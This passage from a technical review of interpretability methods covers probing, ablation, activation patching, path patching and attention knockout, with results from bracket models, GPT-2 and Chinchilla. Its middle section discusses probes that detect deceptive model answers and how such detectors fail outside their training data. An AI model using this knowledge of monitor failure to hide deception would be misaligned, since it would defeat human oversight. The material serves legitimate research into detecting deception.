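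These figures are for words that BERT could see. When the team hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where a phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Across the six properties in the main test, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removing the property.

### A network that matches brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. These strings are simpler than language, which is too complicated for researchers to know in advance which properties a model needs. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and a residual stream of up to 64 dimensions. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models correctly predicted 98.2–100%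 of closing brackets that were at least ten positions after their openers.

The team looked for three variables. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the string ([{}]). The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and it determines which closing bracket is allowed next. Distance is the number of steps between two tokens in the tree that describes the nesting.

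A probe identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. The top of the stack was also visible in the attention weights, since the second layer's head put about 98% or more of its attention on the correct opening bracket. Depth was moderately decodable, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values. For distance, the correlation was 0.35 and R² was −0.17, so the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

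To remove depth and distance, the team deleted the directions that the probes relied on:

h′ = h − Ph

where P picks out the part of h that lies in those directions. Deleting depth caused no loss of accuracy in four versions of the model trained on harder strings. For distance, they varied the number of directions and compared the result with deleting random ones. The table shows the change in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

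| Directions deleted | Distance probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Random directions did more damage at every size shown, presumably because they overlap a little with everything in the stream, including what the output depends on. The figures for 16 and 32 directions varied widely between runs.

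Blocking attention had a much larger effect. Preventing the second layer from attending to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on the harder strings, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. This confirmed that the attention weight was a good guide to the information's route here.

The evidence supports the paper's main conclusion that the models depend on this attention step more than on the decoded directions. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the models never use depth or distance. The team trained their probes on the output of the final block, after attention had found the matching bracket, so deleting directions there can't show whether an earlier step used them.

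Another test suggests that the network's attention uses the probe-aligned directions. Sharma and colleagues removed these directions from the queries and keys that determine attention, which reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. They do not report removing random directions for comparison, and removing up to 32 dimensions from such a small model could be disruptive in itself. They still conclude that these directions take part in attention, and that the mechanism also needs other structure.

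Deleting the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention, even though the task depends on that variable. So a small effect from one deletion is weak evidence that a network doesn't use a variable.

The same architecture gave similar results on simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Blocking the connection from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth also used the first layer, so the connection had to be blocked in both layers. One of the bracket models also did its matching in the first layer. So models trained on the same task can send the same information by different routes.

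### Neurons that a stereotype probe relied on

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for neurons behind social stereotypes in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. Probes trained on the outputs of attention heads distinguished stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences with about 73% accuracy in GPT-2 and 80% in Llama. D'Souza ranked the neurons (here, entries of the heads' outputs) by how much they contributed to the probe's accuracy. Removing roughly the top 5% from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance.

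Setting the high-ranking neurons to zero in the models themselves barely changed their stereotype scores. This score is the percentage of cases in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so 50 means no overall preference. It went from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama.

D'Souza's explanation is redundancy. Other neurons may carry the same information, and later heads can read it again from the input embeddings. A probe using only those embeddings reached 73% accuracy in GPT-2. Alternatively, the probe may have relied on neurons that have little to do with the models' preferences. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations or compare the small changes in the scores with the effect of zeroing random neurons.

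D'Souza also searched GPT-2 by activation level, with no better results. The search looked for neurons that were far more active for a stereotypical word than for the alternatives, and found ratios as high as 707,766. Zeroing the top 100 neurons of each type, one at a time, changed the likelihood of the stereotypical sentence by only 0.01–0.03% on average. A ratio can be very large because its denominator is close to zero, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron was strongly active.

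### When decoding is good evidence

Decoding is more convincing when an intervention has the effect one would expect from the decoded content. Lampinen and colleagues use this as a practical definition, in which a pattern of activity represents some content if one can reliably decode the content from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. The easy and hard features met both conditions. The effect has to match the content because almost any large change to a network has some effect, as changes along random directions did in the bracket models.

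Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that a probe can align with some of the features that a model's answer depends on but not others. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and studied a probe for true and false statements. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

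Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe therefore pointed towards features that the model used, but most of the features best aligned with it had little effect. Removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and activation strength changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features.

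Decoding can also succeed in many places where interventions have little effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe could distinguish spatial problems from logic problems at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, but the causal effect of interventions was concentrated at layer 5.

Researchers can test only the features they have found, so even after a successful intervention they may have missed others. If they chose their targets from the first two principal components, they would confirm the easy feature and never test the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause. They recommend checking whether the known features account for all of the network's behaviour. In their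 example, the easy feature can't explain the second output.

A probe can detect a deceptive answer using any reliable signal, whether or not that signal causes the deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) detected deceptive arguments with over 90% accuracy in some models, although their probes were at chance on models with 1.5 billion weights. They repeatedly deleted the direction a probe had used and looked for another, finding about 20 directions that encoded deception in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in two larger models. This redundancy means that many signals can be used for detection, but it also makes it harder to learn what the network uses by removing only a few directions.

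A detector can fail in situations that differ from its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier probes that recognized strategic deception with an AUROC of 0.96–0.999, but finds that truth probes trained only on cases where the model complied could score near zero on deceptive ones. An AUROC near zero means that the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse. When a model always answers truthfully in the training examples, its answer always matches the truth, so a probe can learn to track the answer instead. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, so the activations still contained information about the truth.

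## Replacing activations to find which components matter

Most of the interventions described so far deleted something, such as a massive activation or the directions a probe relied on. Deletion can show that a network needs a component, but a component may carry several kinds of information, and deleting it removes all of them. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with the value it had on another input. Researchers can choose that input so that only one piece of information changes.

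### The procedure

Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and store the activation of interest, such as the output of one attention head.
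2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's output with the stored value. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Mary", the head's output carries something that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer.

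To measure how far the answer moves, researchers often use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let D be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The normalized effect is

effect = (D(patched) − D(corrupted)) / (D(clean) − D(corrupted))

An effect of 0 means patching changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. GPT-2 Small has three "name mover" heads that attend to the right name and copy it, and four "S-inhibition" heads that largely determine what the name movers do. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads in the corrupted run, the effect was 1.04, slightly more than full recovery.

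The same formula works with probabilities. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a prompt that asks which city the Space Needle is in. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle" lowered it to 0.001. If restoring some activation then raised it to 0.462, the effect would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.5.

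The difference between the two prompts determines what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" traces information about the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces information about the language. Neither change would reveal components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as any that represent that the answer should be a place.

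Even small choices, such as which names to change, affect the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in sentences of this kind and patched one head at a time, they detected at most one of the three name movers. They found all three with nearly every version of the method when they instead changed the two names at the start.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether this disrupts the answer. They call this noising and the procedure above denoising. Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer in a run on the corrupted prompt, while noising tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer in a run on the clean prompt.

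The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output depends on them through a logical AND or OR.

| Output | Restore A in the corrupted run | Break A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| A OR B | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 |

Restoring one component at a time misses two components that only produce the behavior together (an AND), while breaking one at a time misses two that can each produce it alone (an OR). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that a component can be sufficient without being necessary if another one does the same job.

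"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is two random words.

Restoring the neuron alone brings back the correct answer, but restoring the head alone does not, because the second word is still wrong. The neuron still depends on the head. Its stored value comes from the clean run and already reflects the head's output, so restoring the neuron restores the effect of that output too. Breaking either the head or the neuron in a clean run makes the answer wrong, so both contribute to it.

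### Choosing what to measure

Probability is an uneven scale for comparing components. Raising a token's logit by 2, with the other logits unchanged, can increase its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 27% to 73%. Two components that contribute equally to the logit can therefore seem very different in importance. Accuracy is even cruder because it changes only when a component changes whether the right answer ranks first.

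Using probability as the metric can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two "negative name mover" heads, which lower the logit of the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which meant below −0.027 for a negative effect. The original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed, but both were detected when the metric was logit difference.

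Both papers therefore recommend the logit difference, which is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally. But a model running on the corrupted prompt usually favours the wrong name strongly, so a patch that just damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately.

### Corrupting a prompt with noise

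In 2022, Meng and colleagues popularized a version of patching called causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, as in the Space Needle example. Causal tracing needs no second prompt, but a model never receives these noisy embeddings in ordinary use.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in a similar word. When they patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, noise gave a clear peak in the early-middle layers, two to five times higher than the peak from swapping words. On some arithmetic problems in another model, however, swapping gave the sharper result.

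A possible explanation comes from the name-completion task. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. Swapping the repeated name keeps this pattern but exchanges the two names. Adding noise leaves 26% of the attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads has an effect of only 0.49 after noise, compared with 1.04 after a swap. Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism itself as well as remove the information about who is giving the book. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

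Their study covered only models with up to 6 billion weights and only the restoring direction. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers had largely stopped using noise, partly because it can fail to corrupt anything. A model may still give the right answer with slightly less noise than the original study used.

### Zero, the average or another input's value

Patching takes the replacement activation from a second prompt, while ablation usually sets the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. This choice changes what the experiment measures. In the earlier two-unit example, the output was 0.01A + 5B. A was 100 on both inputs, and B was 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, so the output on the second input was 5. The table shows the output on the second input after replacing A or B.

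| Baseline | Output after replacing A | Output after replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 1 |
| Average over the two inputs | 5 | 3.5 |
| Value on the first input | 5 | 2 |

Setting a unit to zero shows what its whole contribution does, including any part that never varies. Using the average shows whether it matters that the unit's value on this input differs from its usual value. Using the value from the first input shows how much of the difference between the two outputs depends on that unit. Only the last two are informative about flow, and both correctly give A no effect. (Massive activations showed the same contrast between zero and the average.)

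Any of these baselines can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Zero may be far from every value that an activation normally takes, and so may the average. For example, a neuron whose activation is always close to either −2 or 2 could have an average of 0. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Chan and colleagues argue for using values from other inputs because zero and average values take a model too far from activations it could actually have.

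A value from another input is one the component does produce, but the patched run combines it with activations from a different prompt, and that combination may never occur in a normal run. In the name-completion example, the patched head's output reflects a sentence in which John gives the book, while the other activations at the same depth still reflect one in which Mary does. Closely matched prompts reduce this problem because fewer activations differ between them.

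Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared baselines by replacing randomly chosen attention neurons, which are the entries of a head's output before its output matrix is applied. They also tried replacing each neuron with its most common value, which they call its peak. Most neurons had a single peak at zero, but some had peaks elsewhere, and at least one had two peaks, neither at zero. The table shows accuracy after they replaced half of the attention neurons. Accuracy is the percentage of tokens predicted correctly for the three language models and the percentage of images classified correctly for ViT.

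| Model | Unchanged | Peak | Average | Zero | Values from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Replacing activations with the peak did the least damage in the language models at this stage, but its advantage was small and did not always last. When the team replaced 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons, zero gave the best accuracy of the three constant baselines (11.2%, compared with 6.4% for the peak).

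Values from other inputs did by far the most damage. These inputs were random characters, random tokens, random pixels or text written by a model, all unrelated to the text or image being processed, so their values gave the network a lot of wrong information. Ordinary patching uses a matched prompt that changes only one thing, so these results are only weak evidence about it, even though they seem to contradict the advice to use values from other inputs.

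Doing little damage is a suitable standard for shrinking a model by removing neurons, but not for tracing information. A researcher tracing a name wants to remove the information about that name, even if this changes the model's answer completely.

### When other components make up for the loss

Suppose that a network computes

Output = max(A, B)

and that A and B both equal 1. Setting A to zero leaves the output at 1, and so does setting B to zero. Setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. Testing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output. Redundancy of this kind was one possible reason why D'Souza's removal of stereotype-related neurons had so little effect.

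In that formula, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. In a language model, later components can also change what they do after an ablation. For example, a later component might add 0 to a logit when an earlier one adds 3, but add 3 itself when the earlier one is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla.

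They distinguished two effects of replacing a layer's output. The total effect is the change in the answer's logit when later layers respond as usual. The direct effect is the change when all later layers keep their outputs from the ordinary run, so that only the layer's own contribution to the final stream changes. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect removing an important layer to have a large total effect because it should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

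To find out why, the team replaced the output of one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared how much each later layer contributed to the answer's logit before and after the replacement. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more.

Part of the recovery came from feed-forward layers. Many late feed-forward layers lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, and they lower it less when an attention layer that supports the answer is missing. At layer 23 of 32, this effect accounted for almost all of the recovery, so self-repair doesn't always mean that another component takes over the missing one's function.

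Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer there that directly adds 10 to the logit would therefore seem to add only about 3 in an ordinary ablation. Researchers had seen similar "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

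McGrath and colleagues conclude that a weak response to ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that the repair is incomplete, so ablation can still detect many of the affected components.

### Removing several components or freezing the later ones

When components are redundant, researchers can remove several together. In the max example, only removing both A and B reveals that they matter. Sharma and colleagues had to do this in one of their models of English sentences, which sent information from subject to verb through both layers.

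Choosing which components to combine is difficult because a model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more. Researchers can narrow the search by starting with a hypothesis about which components produce an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting all the other components at once and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the chosen components can produce the answer without backups outside the set, although some of them may be unnecessary.

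The effect of restoring several components together can't be divided among them by simple addition. Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten neighbouring feed-forward layers together in GPT-2 XL, and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The highest joint effects were 1.4 to 1.75 times the highest sums. The layers may together perform a step that none could perform alone, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, a strong peak for a group of ten layers doesn't mean that the layer at the group's centre is important.

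Another remedy is to freeze the later components at the values they had in the ordinary run, which gives the direct effect. Frozen components can't compensate, so the measurement shows what the ablated component itself was adding. But freezing also blocks the component's normal influence on later components. Direct effects alone would make the early layers of the Chinchilla model seem almost useless. These layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because nearly everything they did passed through later layers.

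Freezing doesn't help in the max example either, because B never changes, so holding it constant still leaves the output at 1 when A is removed. Freezing works only when the other components respond to the removal. Joint removal works for both kinds of redundancy, provided one knows which components to include.

### When the patch removes the problem itself

Restoring a clean activation can also improve an answer without showing which component caused the mistake. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) raises this objection while studying prompts with contradictory examples. In one task, a model sees equations such as "8 ? 6 = 14", works out that the question mark means addition, then solves a new equation. If one example follows a different rule, such as multiplication, accuracy falls by 16 percentage points on average across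 the models and tasks, and by as much as 58.

Jiao and colleagues hypothesise that heads in early and middle layers take in the conflicting example, and that heads in late layers then fail to resolve the conflict in favour of the majority. They wanted to find the late heads. Patching a clean value into an early head could remove the evidence of a conflict, so the late heads would have no conflict to resolve. The answer would improve, and the early head would appear to help resolve the conflict. Jiao and colleagues call such results false positives.

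They argue for this without running the comparison, and whether the result is false depends on the question being asked. The early head affects the answer, so patching would correctly identify it as important, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the head settles conflicts. A similar mistake is possible with the neuron in the Nobel Prize example, because restoring its activation also restores the result of earlier computation.

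Jiao and colleagues instead calculated how much each head's output directly favours the right answer over the wrong one, and looked for heads whose support fell most when they added the bad example. This method keeps the conflict in place but, like freezing, misses heads that act through later components. They then ablated five, eight or ten of the chosen heads. Accuracy on prompts with a conflict improved by 0.9% to 10.3% in relative terms, depending on the model and the number of heads, whereas ablating the same number of random heads lowered it by 0.4% to 4.9%. This supports their selection, although most of the improvements were under 5%.

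### Testing the patch itself

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses a random-head control and a second control that tests what kind of information a patch carries.

The models had to continue patterns of three arbitrary words, following the rule ABA (the third word repeats the first) or ABB (the third repeats the second). Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule 16.5% of the time with one example and 99% with ten. Earlier work had found a three-stage circuit. "Abstraction" heads represent words by their place in the pattern, "induction" heads continue the pattern, and "retrieval" heads find the word that belongs next.

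Wessel took activations from a donor prompt with ten examples and inserted them into a target prompt with one. A matched donor has the same correct answer as the target, so the patch could succeed just by copying that answer. The first control uses a donor that follows the same rule but shares no words with the target. Its answer would be wrong in the target, so any improvement must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular words. The second control patches the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. The table gives accuracy on the ABA rule, with 200 prompts for each figure.

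| Heads patched | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Induction, matched donor | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Induction, donor with different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| All three stages, matched donor | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Random heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |

In Llama, changing the words made no difference, so the induction heads seem to pass on the rule in a form that applies to any words. The donor with different words produced 69% of the matched donor's improvement in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so the heads in those models probably also carry something specific to the words.

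The random heads show how much of an effect to expect from patching alone. In Llama, patching them raised accuracy by 7 points, so some of the 23.5-point gain from the induction heads may not be due to their role in the circuit. In Gemma, patching the random heads lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, so the gain from the induction heads is stronger evidence that their role matters.

Wessel also used prompts with no examples, so the text did not indicate the rule. Patching Gemma's induction and retrieval heads from an ABA donor raised the share of ABA answers from 1% to 56%, and patching them from an ABB donor raised the share of ABB answers from 7.5% to 72.5%. The prompt was the same in both cases, so the inserted activations must have determined which rule the model followed. These donors contained the same final words as the target prompt, so the retrieval heads may have carried over part of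 the answer. But patching only the induction heads, from ABA donors with different words, still raised accuracy from 1% to 23%.

### Importance without a route

A patching result applies only to the prompts and the change that produced it. It also doesn't show where a model stores information or where best to alter it. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, then edited the weights of one feed-forward layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. In most layers, the tracing effect was almost uncorrelated with the edit's success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

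Replacing an activation also doesn't show how its effect reached the output. Suppose that in one network, B reads A and adds twice its value to the output. In another, A adds its value to the output directly, and B reads A and adds the same value again. If A is 1, replacing it with zero lowers the output by 2 in both networks. Replacing B's contribution with zero also lowers the output in both, even though B carries the whole effect in the first network and only amplifies a direct signal in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components can't distinguish these two arrangements, because a change to A reaches everything that reads from A. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which changes what A sends to B but leaves A's other connections as they were.

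## Cutting or patching single connections

A test on a whole component can miss influence that passes through it, because its effects along different connections may cancel. Suppose that A sends its value to B and C. B adds twice that value to the output, and C subtracts twice that value:

Output = 2A (through B) − 2A (through C)

A is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. The table shows the results of running the network on the first input with A's value patched in from the second.

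| Where the new value goes | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Both B and C | 0 |
| Only B | +2 |
| Only C | −2 |

Ordinary activation patching changes what both B and C receive from A. The two resulting effects are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel, and A would appear to have no effect. Patching one connection at a time reveals each effect separately.

Path patching also distinguishes the two networks described at the end of the previous section. Replacing only what A adds directly to the output leaves the output unchanged if A acts entirely through B, but lowers it by 1 if B amplifies A's direct signal.

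### How path patching works

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to study GPT-2 Small. The method requires an original prompt, an altered prompt, a sender and a receiver. The sender is an attention head. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final stream vector from which the model computes its logits.

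1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, giving the sender its value from the altered prompt and freezing every other attention head at its original value.
3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the model on the original prompt once more, with the receiver set to the recorded value and everything after it computed as usual.

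The effect of the connection is the difference between the output of the last run and that of an ordinary run. Freezing the other heads in step 2 stops the sender's change from reaching the receiver through them. In step 4 those heads are no longer frozen, so the change can spread normally from the receiver to the output.

The feed-forward blocks are never frozen. A "direct" connection between two heads therefore includes any route through the feed-forward blocks between them.

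### The route through GPT-2 Small

Wang's team applied the method to the name-completion task from the previous section. In that task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then names John again as the giver, and the model should answer "Mary". Their altered prompts used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They measured the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 on the original prompts. They traced the route backwards from the output.

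The team identified the three name movers by patching each head's connection to the final logits. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. At the last token, these heads put an average of 51% of their attention on the second "John". Patching the S-inhibition heads' connections to the name movers made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

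The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on what earlier heads write at the second "John". Two of these are "duplicate-token" heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. Two others are induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John" and rely on still earlier heads that label each token with the one before it. From start to finish, the main route is:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition and write information about it at the second "John".
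2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last token.
3. There it changes the name movers' queries, which turns their attention away from "John" and towards "Mary".
4. The name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, the team patched in their outputs from sentences with a different repeated name, a different position for its first occurrence, or both. The results roughly followed

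logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 if the position information matches the original sentence and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the information about the name's identity matches, 0 if it is unrelated, and −1 if it is reversed. With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Most of the effect therefore comes from a pointer to where the repeated name first appeared, rather than from the name itself. The pointer changes where later heads attend. Information Flow Routes, the method based on sums of vectors, can't show this change because it holds attention weights constant.

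Two duplicate-token heads in the circuit influence the S-inhibition heads through both the values and keys of the S-inhibition heads, and these two connections have opposite effects. Patching either duplicate-token head as a whole would show only the net effect.

### How complete is the route?

If this account is right, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model choose the wrong name more often. GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time in sentences with an extra mention of "Mary", compared with 0.7% normally. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

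The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside it with averages from the three-name sentences, leaving the feed-forward blocks alone, the logit difference kept 87% of its normal value. But a circuit can reproduce the model's score without containing everything the model uses. A smaller version, without the negative name movers or the backup heads described below, came even closer to the full model's score, but it matched the model much less closely than the full circuit did when the team removed the same groups of heads from both circuit and model.

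Removing all three name movers from the whole model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying (the self-repair described in the previous section). The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Even then, a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

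The role of the feed-forward blocks is also unclear. Knocking out just one of them usually did little harm, but knocking out all of those after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) later reported that GPT-2 Small got 79.7% of such sentences right, whereas Wang's team reported that it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The figures may differ because some other word can score higher than both names. In that case, a circuit tested on the difference between the two names' scores would explain how the model chooses between them, but not every way it can fail.

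### Blocking attention between tokens

Attention knockout cuts the connection between two token positions by setting their attention score to minus infinity before the head converts scores into weights. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the reading token's attention weight on the blocked token is then zero. Researchers usually do this for every head in several neighbouring layers.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cut attention connections in models completing prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct answer is "Apple". The model has to combine the subject ("Beats Music") with the relation ("is owned by"). They tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly. They stopped the last token from attending to either the subject or the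 rest of the prompt, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the sentence.

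The team also found that in GPT-2, the subject's information leaves mainly from its last token. Blocking all the other subject tokens usually left the prediction intact, while blocking the last one typically lowered its probability by 50–100%. Before the transfer, early feed-forward blocks enrich the last token's vector with words related to the subject. Cancelling ten consecutive feed-forward outputs there reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling ten attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

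This split between attention and feed-forward blocks doesn't hold in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than feed-forward blocks. Its knockouts cut off the output of a whole attention or feed-forward block, so they test which components matter but not which tokens the information comes from.

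### When attention goes elsewhere

Attention weights must sum to one, so blocking one token increases the weights on the others. In the earlier example with attention weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, blocking the first token raises the other two to 0.5 each. If their transformed values have length 6, the vector each one sends lengthens from about 0.64 to 3, so the knockout removes one vector but also makes two others almost five times as long.

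Redistributed attention matters most for attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention but have short value vectors. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token did substantial damage whatever that token was. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, but by only up to 40% when they left the first token unblocked. They attribute the difference to a bias towards the first position. Redistributed attention could explain part of it, although they did not test this.

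One can avoid redistribution by leaving the attention weights unchanged and setting the blocked token's value vector to zero for that reader. This removes the token's contribution without increasing the contributions of other tokens, but it also removes any part of that contribution that is constant.

Blocking a connection in one layer doesn't affect information that crossed it in earlier layers, so Geva's team blocked several layers at once. In GPT-2, blocking the connection from the relation in a single layer made no significant difference. Blocking a connection across many layers still leaves indirect routes open, since a third token can attend to the blocked token and pass the information on. A connection may therefore have carried information even if blocking it has little effect, and a large effect doesn't rule out other routes.

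### Comparing attention weights with blocked connections

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, Akhil P and Shaik, 2026) applies attention knockout to Laya, a model with 421 million weights that chooses among written options without generating text. Each option has a name and a description, such as "billing" followed by a sentence about which requests belong there. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from the vector at that marker.

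The researchers moved each name onto another option's description. In a sample of 320 of these questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name but the wrong description 66.9% of the time. They then blocked different connections in layers 14–17 of the model's 28 layers, numbered from zero.

| Connection blocked | Followed the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Marker to its option's name | 16.2% |
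| Marker to its option's description | 86.2% |

Blocking attention to the name lowered accuracy on questions with the original names only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question, the other options or the text being classified changed the 66.9% figure by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window. The name did not travel through the description tokens either, since blocking their attention to the name had little effect even when done in all 28 layers.

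Activation patching gave similar timing. The researchers copied activations from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names and measured how much of the correct option's lead returned (1 means all of it). These figures are for the two sets of options they used to select components.

| Layer | Restore the markers | Restore the names |
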